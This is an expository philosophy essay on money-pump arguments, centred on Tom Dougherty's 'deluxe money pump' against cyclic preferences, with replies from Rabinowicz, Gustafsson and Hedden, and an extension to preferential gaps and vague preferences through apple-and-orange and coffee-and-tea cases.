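# Tom Dougherty's "A Deluxe Money Pump" and its bearing on vague or incomplete values

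## Money pumps and the reply from foresight

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent, following its own preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The first appeared in a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited the idea to Norman Dalkey. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Tom Dougherty builds one meant to work even on an agent who foresees the loss. His target is cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. He does not discuss agents with vague or incomplete values, who may have no settled preference between A and B, so whether his argument applies to them is a further question.

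### Preferences, gaps and cycles

Someone who is indifferent between two identical cans of soup will prefer one if it becomes a cent cheaper. Someone with a preferential gap between two options also prefers neither, but a slight change to one of them may not create a preference. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange. She still has no preference when the apple gets slightly worse, which shows that she was not indifferent. Gustafsson calls a slightly worse version of an option A a souring and writes it A−. For example, A− could be A with a small payment required.

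His example of a preference cycle involves sugar in coffee. You cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and you prefer less sugar when you cannot taste the difference. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you have a sweet tooth. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. None of these preferences is silly on its own, so it takes an argument to show that something is wrong with holding all three.

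Expected utility theory holds that rational preferences rank options by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities, measured on a single scale. Such a scale requires all the options to stand in one ranking, with ties allowed, and two axioms secure this. Completeness requires that, of any two options, one is at least as preferred as the other, which rules out gaps in the ranking. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z, which rules out cycles.

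### Jones and Mr Whippee

Dougherty's agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns a pint of vanilla. Mr Whippee, who sells ice cream, tells her in advance which trades he will offer. First he will offer her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla plus any amount of money she chooses above zero. If she accepts, he will offer her chocolate for the strawberry. If she accepts that too, he will offer her vanilla for the chocolate.

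Her preferences recommend each of these trades. When she has made all three she holds a pint of vanilla, as she did at the start, and has less money. Mr Whippee can then begin again, and after enough rounds she has no money left. (He has to hold her to the price she first named. Otherwise she could pay a dollar, then fifty cents, then twenty-five, and never lose more than two dollars however long he kept at it.)

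The story works even if Mr Whippee is not a swindler. Dougherty suggests imagining him as a kindly old man who wants people to have the ice cream they like and asks for a token fee. Jones still does what she prefers at every step, and as a result she ends up with less money and no better off in any respect.

The usual answer is that Jones would see the loss coming and refuse the first trade. As Frederic Schick put it in 1986, a person who sees what is in store for him "need not act as if he wore blinders". Jones has heard the whole programme, so she knows that accepting would eventually leave her with her vanilla and no money, whereas refusing lets her keep both.

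This is a serious reply, because a defender of the argument cannot avoid it by supposing that Jones knows less than Mr Whippee. People often lose to better-informed traders without being irrational. For the loss to count against her preferences, Jones must know everything Mr Whippee knows, and once she does, she seems able to protect herself.

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains how in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). Suppose Jones is a sophisticated chooser, who predicts her later choices, starting with the last, and uses those predictions to make her current choice. This method is also called backward induction. In a single round of trades, she would swap chocolate for vanilla at the third trade, since she prefers vanilla. At the second trade, continuing would therefore leave her with vanilla less the payment, while stopping would leave her with strawberry less the payment. She prefers strawberry,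 so she would stop. Accepting the first trade would therefore leave her with strawberry less the payment, which she prefers to vanilla, so she accepts it and then stops trading.

So foresight protects her from the pump, though not quite as Schick described, since she takes the first trade. The result holds for any pump in which a refusal ends the trading. A sophisticated chooser correctly foresees where the first trade will lead, and she makes it only if she prefers that outcome to what she already has.

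### A seller who asks again

All of this depends on refusals being final. Rabinowicz changed that feature so that if the agent turns down an offer, the seller repeats it at the next stage. In Dougherty's retelling, Mr Whippee makes exactly three offers, and each depends on what Jones is holding. If she has vanilla, he offers strawberry for it and some money. If she has strawberry, he offers chocolate, and if she has chocolate, he offers vanilla.

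Jones could still keep her vanilla and her money by refusing three times. We can work out whether she will by reasoning back from the last offer. In the table, a minus sign means "less the payment", and the outcomes for the first and second offers take into account what she would do at later offers.

| Offer | Jones holds | Ends with, if she accepts | Ends with, if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
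| Third | chocolate− | vanilla− | chocolate− |
| Third | strawberry− | chocolate− | strawberry− |
| Third | vanilla | strawberry− | vanilla |
| Second | strawberry− | vanilla− | chocolate− |
| Second | vanilla | chocolate− | strawberry− |
| First | vanilla | vanilla− | chocolate− |

At the third offer nothing is left to predict. Whatever Jones is holding, Mr Whippee is offering something she prefers, so she accepts.

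At the second offer, she accepts whether or not she made the first trade. If she made it, she now holds strawberry. Accepting again would get her chocolate, which she would swap for vanilla at the third offer, finishing with vanilla less the payment. If she refused, she would be offered chocolate again, take it, and finish with chocolate less the payment. She accepts because she prefers vanilla to chocolate. If she refused the first trade, she still has vanilla. Accepting now would get her strawberry, which she would then swap for chocolate, whereas if she refused she would finish with strawberry. She accepts because she prefers chocolate to strawberry.

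If she accepts the first offer, she will accept the other two and finish with vanilla less the payment. If she refuses it, she will still accept the other two and finish with chocolate less the payment. She prefers the first outcome, so she makes all three trades and pays for the pint she started with, even though she foresaw the whole sequence. She would rather keep the vanilla for free, but she correctly expects that, given her preferences, she would not keep refusing. Rabinowicz proves the same result for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, provided the payments never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

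Jones would escape the pump if she could hold herself to a plan. Resolute choice, whose main defender is Edward McClennen, is the policy of adopting a plan and keeping to it even when one would otherwise have chosen differently. A resolute Jones might decide at the outset to trade twice and then stop with chocolate. She would then turn down the vanilla at the third offer, which she would have taken without the plan. A sophisticated Jones cannot count on that plan, because she predicts that she would abandon it. Rabinowicz grants that resolute choosers can avoid the pump, so long as they can find some outcome in the cycle worth choosing, but he denies that rationality demands resoluteness. He regards it as a useful capacity for self-control that people have in varying degrees.

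He also thinks that a sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences can lose money in this way, but that the loss does not by itself show the preferences to be irrational. Isaac Levi went further and argued that Jones cannot choose, at the first offer, to refuse all three. She controls only that first decision and can only predict the later ones, so she never picks an option that is worse than another she has, and her loss is a kind of tax on her preferences. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, replies that one can alter the case so that Jones could settle the whole sequence at the start but still decides trade by trade. He concludes only that someone who is going to make decisions piecemeal had better not have preferences like these.

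### Trusting one's later self

Dougherty presses a more technical worry about the table. Some of its rows describe positions that Jones can reach only by choosing badly. By backward induction, she should accept the first offer, so if she reaches the second offer still holding vanilla, she has already made a mistake by the method's own standard. Yet the method still requires her to assume that her later choices will be rational, even though she now has fresh evidence to the contrary. This is an old objection in game theory. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) says that defending backward induction as a general method requires very strong assumptions, and adds, "Too strong, many would say."

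He had seen the difficulty in 2000. He observed that, in the pump that ends at a refusal, only the last choice comes after a mistake, and by then the agent has no further choices to predict. Dougherty quotes this remark as if it were about the repeated-offer pump and calls it a slip. That is a little unfair, since the remark is true of the pump it describes, and only a footnote extends "these remarks" to the repeated-offer pump. But Dougherty is right about the repeated-offer pump, because Jones reaches the second offer after one refusal, with a third still to come.

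Rabinowicz also argued that in such cases, if the series is short and the agent starts out firmly convinced that she reasons by backward induction, she can explain away a past departure as an isolated mistake that will not recur. Dougherty credits him too with observing that in a three-offer pump she cannot have evidence of *repeated* irrationality until the final choice.

Dougherty thinks this is not fully general, because it covers only agents who are firmly confident in themselves. An agent with weaker confidence, or with some independent reason to think that her mistakes come in clusters, might lose faith in herself after just one. He adds a simpler version of the worry, which does not depend on what Jones would come to think along the way. Before the first offer, Jones has to predict that she would choose rationally even after refusing twice in a row. A reasonably self-confident person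 might judge that two isolated mistakes would be quite a coincidence, and that if she did refuse twice, the most likely explanation would be that she is partly disposed to act irrationally. She would then not be justified in predicting that her third choice would be rational.

Suppose Jones has that doubt and thinks that after two refusals she would refuse again. Then at the second offer, having refused once, she is choosing between chocolate less the payment and her original vanilla for free, so she refuses. At the first offer she is choosing between vanilla less the payment and vanilla for free, so she refuses that too, and the pump fails. But her two refusals were then rational choices, not mistakes, so a doubt about the third offer tends to remove the reason for having it.

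Suppose Jones expects that if she accepted the first trade, she would refuse the next two and end up with strawberry minus the payment. If she refused the first trade, she expects that she would accept the next two and end up with chocolate minus the payment. She prefers chocolate, so she should refuse the first trade. She predicts that she would choose badly only after making the mistake of accepting it. Gustafsson uses a case like this to show that the pump works only if Jones keeps trusting herself after she has chosen irrationally, and he finds it implausible that rationality requires this of her.

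Rabinowicz came to agree that his pump has this weakness. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, replace it with a pump in which accepting any offer ends the trading. In the ice-cream version, Mr Whippee first offers to let Jones pay a little to keep her vanilla. If she declines, he offers to swap it for chocolate, and if she declines that, for strawberry. Assume that the payment is too small to reverse her preference for vanilla over chocolate. Jones would accept the last offer, because she prefers strawberry to vanilla. Declining the second offer would therefore leave her with strawberry, and she prefers chocolate, so she would accept the second offer. Declining the first would therefore leave her with chocolate, so she pays to keep the vanilla.

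This reasoning does not require Jones to keep trusting her own rationality after a mistake. Suppose that declining the first offer were rational. Jones would then reach the second offer still confident that she would choose rationally. If declining that offer were also rational, she would decline it expecting to end up with strawberry. But she prefers the chocolate on offer to strawberry, so declining the second offer is not rational, and she would take the chocolate. Since she prefers vanilla minus the payment to chocolate, declining the first offer is not rational either.

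That pump was not yet available when Dougherty wrote, six years earlier. He accepted that the debate about backward induction was still open, and looked for an argument that did not depend on settling it. He therefore gave Jones a pint of each flavour, so that she would not need to predict her later choices.

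## The deluxe money pump and those who would escape it

In the deluxe version, Jones starts with one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. Mr Whippee announces the same three trades: strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. This time he will make all three offers even if she refuses an earlier one, and she will always have the pint he asks for because she starts with every flavour. Dougherty assumes her preferences between single pints don't depend on how much ice cream she has.

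Jones can answer the three offers in eight ways. The table lists what she would own after each.

| Outcome | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | refuse | accept | accept | 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | accept | accept | refuse | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | refuse | accept | refuse | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
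| 5 | accept | refuse | accept | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | refuse | refuse | accept | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 7 | accept | refuse | refuse | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 8 | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Suppose Jones will accept the second and third offers. Her answer to the first then decides between outcomes 1 and 2. In outcome 1 she has an extra pint of strawberry, and in outcome 2 she has an extra pint of vanilla and her money. She prefers outcome 1, so she prefers to accept. If she will answer the later offers differently, she is choosing between 3 and 4, 5 and 6, or 7 and 8, and each pair differs in the same way. So she prefers to accept the first trade whatever she does later. Choosing an option for this kind of reason is called dominance reasoning.

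The other two trades work the same way. Accepting the second gives her a pint of chocolate in place of a pint of strawberry (compare 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7, and 4 with 8). Accepting the third gives her vanilla in place of chocolate (1 with 3, 2 with 4, 5 with 7, and 6 with 8). Jones therefore accepts all three and ends up with outcome 1, which gives her the same ice cream as outcome 8 but less money.

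She can't avoid this by looking over the whole table and aiming for the package she likes best, because for every row she prefers some other row. She prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 6, and 6 to 8, because each of those preferences depends on a single pint. She also prefers 8 to 1, because 8 gives her the same ice cream for free. Her preferences over whole packages therefore go round in a circle, just as her preferences over flavours do.

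Foresight doesn't help her either. If she predicts that she will accept the later trades, she can see that she will end up with a loss. But refusing the first trade would then lead to outcome 2, not outcome 8, and she prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2. If she predicts that she will refuse the later trades, she is choosing between outcomes 7 and 8, and she still prefers to accept. So she doesn't need to predict her later answers, as long as they don't depend on her answer now.

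### Separability and independence

Dougherty assumes that Jones's preferences over single pints are separable, and he admits that this limits the argument. His example is Smith, whose preferences form a cycle over single pints but are transitive whenever she has at least two. In the deluxe case she always has three pints, so the cycle never affects her choices. Dougherty finds Smith's preferences intuitively irrational, and he calls it unsatisfying that he cannot see how to extend his argument to her.

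Separability is a demanding condition even for preferences about ice cream. Someone with strawberry in the freezer may prefer a pint of vanilla to a second pint of strawberry, even if she would choose strawberry when she had neither.

Dougherty concedes that the argument also does not cover cycles among things that do not come in units. The original 1955 money pump, which Gustafsson retells, involves such a cycle. A candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because he values each better title more than the $500 he gives up. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more. Dougherty's argument would require him to start with all three posts, which a dean could hardly give him.

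The second assumption is that Jones's choices are causally independent. Suppose accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the other two, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them. Her first choice would then be between outcomes 1 and 8, and she should refuse the trade.

Dougherty gives two conditions that he thinks would together secure independence. Jones's choices must not change her later preferences, and she must base each choice solely on her preferences. The first seems fair, since asking whether cyclic preferences are rational requires considering an agent who keeps them. The second allows her to choose irrationally by reasoning badly from her preferences, so long as nothing else influences her.

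Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that these conditions are enough. One choice might make Jones irrational later without changing her preferences, and she might then turn down a trade precisely because she prefers to accept it. Suppose that refusing the first trade would make her irrational in this way. She would then refuse the other two and keep everything, whereas if she accepted the first trade, she would accept all three. She should therefore refuse the first trade, even though both of Dougherty's conditions hold.

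Dougherty could repair this by adding that Jones's earlier choices do not affect how well she reasons from her preferences. The addition is small, but it brings his assumption closer to the one he wanted to avoid. Rabinowicz's repeated-offer pump works only if Jones trusts that she would stay rational after a bad first choice. Dougherty's works only if she thinks that a bad first choice would not affect how rational she was later. This assumption is weaker, because she might expect to be irrational either way.

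Dougherty thinks there is a reasonable case that his assumption is the less controversial of the two, but he presents the arguments as complements. He says that if either backward induction or dominance reasoning is legitimate, an agent with cyclic preferences can be pumped. That is true of Jones, but whether Smith or the candidate with three contracts can be pumped still depends on backward induction.

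### Keeping to a plan

A resolute Jones decides at the start to refuse all three trades and sticks to that plan, so she keeps her ice cream and her money. Dougherty's argument does not apply to her because she breaks his second condition by acting on a plan and not only on her preferences.

Jones needs some reason to pick that plan, since she likes every outcome in the table less than some other. Gustafsson considers a rule for such cases, which lets you choose an option unless you prefer some other available option both to it and to everything you like less than it. Outcome 1 fails this test because Jones prefers outcome 8 both to it and to outcomes 2, 3 and 5, the only ones she likes less than outcome 1. Outcome 8 passes, so she could at least sensibly plan to refuse everything.

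Gustafsson objects to her carrying it out. After she has refused twice, Mr Whippee offers her vanilla for her chocolate. She prefers vanilla, and if the description of each outcome already includes everything she cares about, she has no reason to refuse. Choosing against her preference at that moment would be irrational.

The philosopher David Gauthier defended this kind of steadfastness by arguing that following the plan may turn out better for you than never having adopted it. Without the plan Jones would have finished with outcome 1, and with it she gets outcome 8. Gustafsson grants that this argument may be persuasive when Jones adopts the plan. But by the third offer outcome 1 is no longer available, and abandoning the plan would now get her outcome 6, which she prefers to outcome 8.

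A defender of resolute choice can answer that Gustafsson uses two standards. He tells Jones to judge the last trade only by what she can still get, but then faults her preferences because she makes all three trades when she could have done better by refusing them all. Gustafsson discusses a similar complaint by Johanna Thoma, who argues that money-pump arguments fail if they combine backward induction with a judgement on the whole course of action. He replies that holding both standards is harmless because they never conflict for someone who obeys expected utility theory. That is true, but a resolute Jones rejects the first standard, and Gustafsson gives her no new reason to accept it. Rabinowicz avoids this difficulty because he judges the rationality of each action separately and does not treat the loss as proof that Jones is irrational.

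Jones might instead care about keeping to her plans. She would then rather keep her chocolate and stick to the plan than have vanilla and break it, so refusing would no longer go against her preferences. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply and having once decided on it is not a further reason. He says much the same about a wish not to be money pumped, since a missed chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

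He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, which would not restrict what people may care about. But some restriction seems necessary, because if any difference between outcomes could matter to a rational agent, we could excuse any series of choices by describing the outcomes finely enough. A defender can accept that and still ask why we should adopt this particular restriction. Many people take satisfaction in doing what they set out to do, and it is not obvious that this is less reasonable than liking strawberry.

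In another kind of resoluteness, adopting the plan changes Jones's preferences, so that she would rather keep what she has. That breaks Dougherty's first condition, but it is a poor defence of her original preferences, because she has to give them up to escape.

### Self-regulation

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, suggests another way out, self-regulation. As Gustafsson explains it, where you can, you avoid any option that might lead, through later rational choices, to a result you would not have picked from the full list at the start. For Jones, accepting the first trade leads to outcome 1, which fails the test described above. So she refuses, provided that refusing leads to something that passes. She could still take the chocolate and then the vanilla afterwards, and finish with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money.

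But she would have refused the first trade while expecting to accept the other two, and so would have chosen outcome 2 over outcome 1, even though she prefers outcome 1. Gustafsson objects similarly to self-regulation in the upfront pump, where it requires the agent to refuse the first offer although there is a good argument that refusing is irrational. Ahmed replies that such an agent still avoids the loss. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant, because the question is whether her preferences are rational, not whether she can protect her money. Ahmed also proposes that an agent should take her later choices as given and choose an option whose result she would have picked from the full list. Gustafsson thinks this defends self-regulation by assuming it.

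He then constructs a pump that also works on self-regulating agents. Suppose Jones has a ticket that will win her a pint of vanilla, strawberry or chocolate, each with a one-in-three chance. Mr Whippee offers to let her keep the ticket for a small fee. If she declines, he will wait for the draw and then offer, for twice the fee, to exchange whatever she has won for the flavour she prefers to it. She knows that she would accept, provided the double fee is small enough. Declining would therefore leave her with the same chance of each flavour but cost her two fees, so she pays one fee now. Self-regulation does not prevent this, because although she would rather keep the ticket for free than face either outcome, the policy rules out a bad result only when she can avoid it.

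### A dilemma with oneself

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, accepts that an agent like Jones will make all three trades, but denies that this is enough to make her preferences irrational. He uses Dougherty's construction, with pies instead of ice cream and a ten-cent payment at every trade.

Hedden's argument, like Levi's, depends on what counts as an option. A hiker who seriously doubts that she can cross a swollen creek is hardly irrational to look for another crossing, even if she could get across. Hedden concludes that what you rationally ought to do depends on what you believe is under your control, and that your only options are the decisions you can make now. At the first offer, Jones can decide to refuse all three trades, but if she doesn't expect to carry out that decision, making it will not get her outcome 8. The whole series of trades was never an option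 for her, so it cannot be something she ought not to have done. If she does expect to carry out the decision, she should make it and will avoid the loss, but then her choices are no longer independent in Dougherty's sense.

Hedden compares her position to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players prefers to defect whatever the other does. They both defect, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. People do not usually conclude that either player is irrational, or that the pair is. Hedden thinks we should say the same about one person at different times.

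Gustafsson answers that the two players have different preferences, whereas Jones has the same preferences throughout. The first player prefers mutual defection to cooperating alone. The second prefers that the first cooperate alone to mutual cooperation. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. These preferences also form a circle, but neither player has all of them, as Jones has all of hers. If her preferences were transitive, then preferring 1 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 to 8 would commit her to preferring 1 to 8, and ending up with 1 would be no loss. Gustafsson adds that her later selves know what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no trouble coordinating.

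Hedden also urges caution because of a puzzle from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to you one at a time. You will go to Hell if you eat infinitely many and to Heaven otherwise. You care most about going to Heaven, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. One slice can never make the difference between eating finitely many and infinitely many, so eating each slice is better whatever you do with the others. You therefore eat them all and go to Hell. Dominance reasoning can thus lead to disaster even when there seems to be nothing wrong with your preferences.

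This does not carry over to Jones, because she faces only three offers. We can get from outcome 8 to outcome 1 by changing one refusal at a time to an acceptance, and she prefers the result of each change. If her preferences were transitive, she would therefore have to prefer outcome 1 to outcome 8. The same holds for any finite number of offers. But changing one answer at a time never gets you from eating no slices to eating infinitely many, so transitive preferences do not protect you from Satan in this way.

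However, Hedden's account of options does not depend on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who accepts this account can agree with Hedden that Jones's preferences look irrational, but deny that her loss makes them irrational.

### What the upfront pump leaves to Dougherty

In the upfront pump, Jones pays at once to keep her vanilla because she would otherwise swap it later. This pump avoids both of the assumptions that caused trouble above. Jones doesn't need to trust that she would be rational after a mistake, and since she only ever has one pint, it doesn't matter what she would prefer if she had several. The pump therefore works on Smith and on the candidate with three contracts. A resolute agent can still escape it by refusing every offer.

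Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the pump so that it can take any amount of money. Suppose Jones keeps each preference in the cycle despite a one-cent difference in price, however much she has already agreed to pay. They give her a very long list of offers that go round the cycle repeatedly, with the price falling by a cent each time. The first offer is to keep what she has for a little over a million dollars. She reasons back from the end of the list and accepts it.

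John Cantwell had earlier proposed a pump that, like Dougherty's, does not use backward induction. Whatever the agent chooses first, she ends up paying for something she could have had for free. But it may not be the thing she started with, so she may end up better off than she was. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that there is then no clear sense in which anyone has exploited her. Dougherty's pump always returns Jones to the ice cream she began with.

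The deluxe pump also works on people who would escape the upfront pump. If Jones treated each of the upfront offers as if it were the last, she would see no point in paying for vanilla she already had. She would refuse to swap it for chocolate, accept the strawberry, and lose nothing. In the deluxe pump, she makes all three trades whether or not she looks ahead.

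## What happens when the values are incomplete or vague

Jones accepts every trade because she prefers what she would get to what she would give up. Someone with a preferential gap has no such preference, so she lacks this reason to trade, but she also has no reason to refuse. Dougherty does not discuss gaps, but we can adapt his money pump to them.

### An apple and an orange

Brown has an apple and an orange. She has a gap between the two fruits, and between two apples and two oranges, and a dollar on either side does not close it. As with Jones's ice cream, her attitude to each fruit does not depend on what else she has. A greengrocer tells her that he will make her two offers. First he will offer an orange for an apple and a dollar. Then, whatever she answers, he will offer an apple for an orange. (The example is not Dougherty's, and neither are the calculations below.)

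| Outcome | First offer | Second offer | Apples | Oranges | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | accept | refuse | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | refuse | accept | 2 | 0 | no |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | 1 | 1 | no |

If Brown will accept the second offer, her first answer decides between outcomes 1 and 3. She gets either an extra orange, or an extra apple and her dollar, and she prefers neither. If she will refuse the second offer, her first answer decides between 2 and 4, which differ in the same way. Her second answer decides between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and in both cases she is comparing an apple with an orange. So dominance reasoning never settles whether she should accept or refuse. But outcome 1 is outcome 4 minus a dollar, so Brown can lose a dollar for nothing without ever choosing something she likes less than the alternative in front of her.

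Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires every losing step. The deluxe pump forces Jones to lose money. In the greengrocer's version, rationality permits Brown's loss but doesn't require it, and if she decided on each offer by tossing a coin, she would suffer the loss a quarter of the time. That loss is also the only outcome in her table that she likes less than another, whereas Jones likes each of her eight outcomes less than some other.

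Brown would avoid the money pump if she preferred having one of each fruit to having two of the same. If she accepted the first offer, she would have two oranges and would want to swap one for an apple. If she refused it, she would have one of each and would want to keep them. At the first offer, she would therefore be choosing between outcomes 1 and 4, and she would refuse. But her preferences would no longer be separable, and she would have no gap at the second offer.

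Patrick Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, gives a case of the same form and cites Dougherty's paper in discussing such conflicts. You can't decide between coffee and tea, and adding a dollar to either doesn't help. On Monday you choose between coffee with a dollar and tea. On Tuesday you choose between tea with a dollar and coffee. Either choice seems fine on each day. But if you take the tea on Monday and the coffee on Tuesday, you end up with just one of each, when the opposite choices would have given you one of each and two dollars.

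Wu points out that it takes three principles to turn this into an argument against the gap:

- If you may make a choice when you face it alone, you may also make it as part of a series.
- If you may make each choice in a series, you may choose the series.
- If you may choose a series, you may choose its result over the result of the opposite choices, when someone offers you the two results directly.

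Together, these principles imply that you may pick coffee and tea over coffee, tea and two dollars, which is absurd if you value money. Wu concludes that we should give up this set of principles rather than the gap.

Wu argues that the principles mix two ways of choosing over time. You can judge each choice by its own effects, or you can look at everything a series of choices might lead to and pick a series with one of the best results. The two approaches agree when preferences are transitive and there are finitely many choices, so people can easily assume that both always apply. Wu suggests that only the second might apply to the coffee and tea, since the same person gets both drinks. If so, taking the tea on Monday might be fine by itself but not if you are going to take the coffee on Tuesday.

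A similar set of principles counts against cyclic preferences, but it starts from choices that you must make rather than choices that you may make. Wu thinks it would look ad hoc to keep that set while rejecting the one that counts against gaps. But there is a reason to treat them differently, since Jones cannot follow her preferences at every trade and avoid the loss, whereas Brown can do so in three ways. We can object to preferences that make a loss unavoidable without objecting to preferences that merely fail to prevent one.

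Wu describes the coffee and the tea as "on a par", a term associated with Ruth Chang. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurable values, Chang asks whether anyone can justify a choice between incommensurable options, and argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. If coffee and tea are like that, someone who prefers neither is not mistaken, and a dollar need not change her mind.

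In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) examine more formally whether one can infer incompleteness from this sort of insensitivity. They find that the insensitivity need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably does so only if the underlying ranking is complete. Someone with a complete ranking would have to treat tea as tied with both coffee and coffee plus a dollar, although she prefers the coffee with the dollar.

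### The precaution pump

An opponent of gaps would have a stronger case with a pump that forced the loss, and Gustafsson tries to build one. He begins with a simpler pump, for which he cites Chang. You have an apple, A, which you can keep or swap for an orange, B. If you swap, you can then exchange the orange for A−, which is the same apple but with a small payment required. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but if you make both, you have paid for an apple you could have kept for free.

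Gustafsson thinks a rational agent would not make the first swap. Making both swaps would be irrational, and he holds that a series of choices can be irrational only if the agent's preferences or beliefs are irrational or one of the choices is. If the preferences and beliefs are rational, then one of the swaps must be irrational. It isn't the second, because by then the original apple is gone and you don't prefer the orange to the soured apple. So it must be the first. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what you will do later, so the first swap is irrational even if you would then keep the orange. Making it might leave you with a soured apple, and it cannot get you anything you prefer to the apple you have.

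A more general version of this precaution protects Brown from the greengrocer. If she accepts his first offer, she might end up with outcome 1, which is worse than outcome 4, and neither result of refusing is worse than either result of accepting. So she refuses and keeps her dollar. In Wu's case, the same reasoning leads you to take the coffee with the dollar on Monday.

Precaution does not help in every case. In an example that Gustafsson takes from Peter Hammond, you first choose between two menus, one with A and B− and the other with A− and B. Whichever menu you choose, you may end up paying for something that the other menu offered for free. But you may also end up with A or B and pay nothing, so you are still not forced into a loss.

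Gustafsson then builds a pump that uses the agent's precaution against her. Suppose Brown has only an apple this time, and that her gap between the fruits remains even when one comes with two dollars more than the other. She knows in advance that she will face up to four choices.

| Step | She can take | Or she can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | her apple, for $1 | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | her apple, for $2 | go on to step 3 |
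| 3 | an orange, for free | go on to step 4 |
| 4 | an orange, for $1 | keep her apple, for free |

At step 4 she has no preference between keeping the apple for free and getting an orange for a dollar, so she might do either. At step 3, going on might therefore leave her with an orange that cost a dollar, which is worse than the free orange on offer, and it could not get her anything she prefers to the free orange. So by precaution she takes the free orange. This means that at step 2 she is choosing between paying two dollars for her apple and going on to get a free orange. She has no preference between these, so again she might do either. At step 1, going on might cost her two dollars for the apple, and it could not get her anything she prefers to the apple for one dollar. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the apple for free by going on to step 4 and keeping it there.

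As with the upfront pump, Brown does not need to trust herself after a mistake. If she could reach step 4 without choosing irrationally, she would still trust herself there, and precaution would make it irrational to go on from step 3. So she could not have reached step 4 that way. If she could reach step 3 without choosing irrationally, she would take the orange there, and precaution would make it irrational to go on from step 1. The remaining possibility is that she could rationally reach step 2 but not rationally go beyond it. She would then pay two dollars at step 2, so she should have paid one at step 1.

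The pump also requires the gap to remain whether Brown makes a small payment for the apple or for the orange, since she might pay for either. Gustafsson argues that whatever makes the fruits hard to compare should do so whichever one she pays for. The argument depends more on another assumption, that at each step Brown considers only what she can still get. Gustafsson needs this assumption to claim that she might take the orange for a dollar at step 4, after turning down a free one.

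### Sticking with the apple

Brown could decide at the start to keep her apple, and then keep it. Gustafsson calls this the Conservative Approach, and traces it to Rabinowicz: an agent follows her plan as long as she does not prefer to depart from it. At the first two steps, Brown refuses to pay for an apple she already has. At the last two, she turns down oranges she does not prefer to the apple. She never chooses against a preference, whereas a resolute Jones has to turn down vanilla she would rather have.

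Gustafsson objects that it would not be irrational for Brown to abandon the plan at step 4. When she made it, her only reason not to pay a dollar for an orange was that she could get one for free. By step 4 the free orange is gone, and having missed it is a sunk cost. Since she does not prefer the apple to the orange less a dollar, she might take either, and the argument for paying at step 1 succeeds.

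Gustafsson seems right about step 4. But Brown only needs good reason to expect that she won't change her mind, even if changing it would not be irrational, and Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz emphasises this expectation. Perhaps she has always kept what she had when she didn't prefer the alternative. Then she can expect to end up with her apple if she goes on from step 3, and she does not prefer an orange to the apple.

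Gustafsson replies to a similar objection, about someone who is certain how she will break ties. His argument for precaution does not depend on what the agent expects. Suppose Brown surprised herself at step 4 and paid for the orange. She would have paid for something she could have had for free, so on his view she must have been irrational somewhere, and that could only have been at step 3.

But this assumes that she acted irrationally and was not just unlucky. That is plausible if she had no idea what she would do at step 4, but much less plausible if she had excellent evidence that she would keep the apple. She would then have made a false prediction about herself, which a rational person can do.

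This defence is limited because it relies on a habit that Brown's preferences do not give her. Someone with the same gap but without the habit has no answer yet to Gustafsson's argument. Brown can, however, acquire the habit without ever having to act against her preferences, whereas any habit that made Jones refuse all three trades would make her turn down something she prefers.

### Vague preferences

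So far Brown has definitely had no preference between the fruits, but she might instead have a vague preference. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, considers comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. You may not want to say that you like either at least as much as the other. This could mean that your preferences have a gap, or that you have a complete ranking but it is indeterminate which one.

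Both differ from not having compared the careers yet. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things a certain way if you compared them. Your preferences can therefore be complete before you have formed an opinion about every pair of options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing the answer to every sum.

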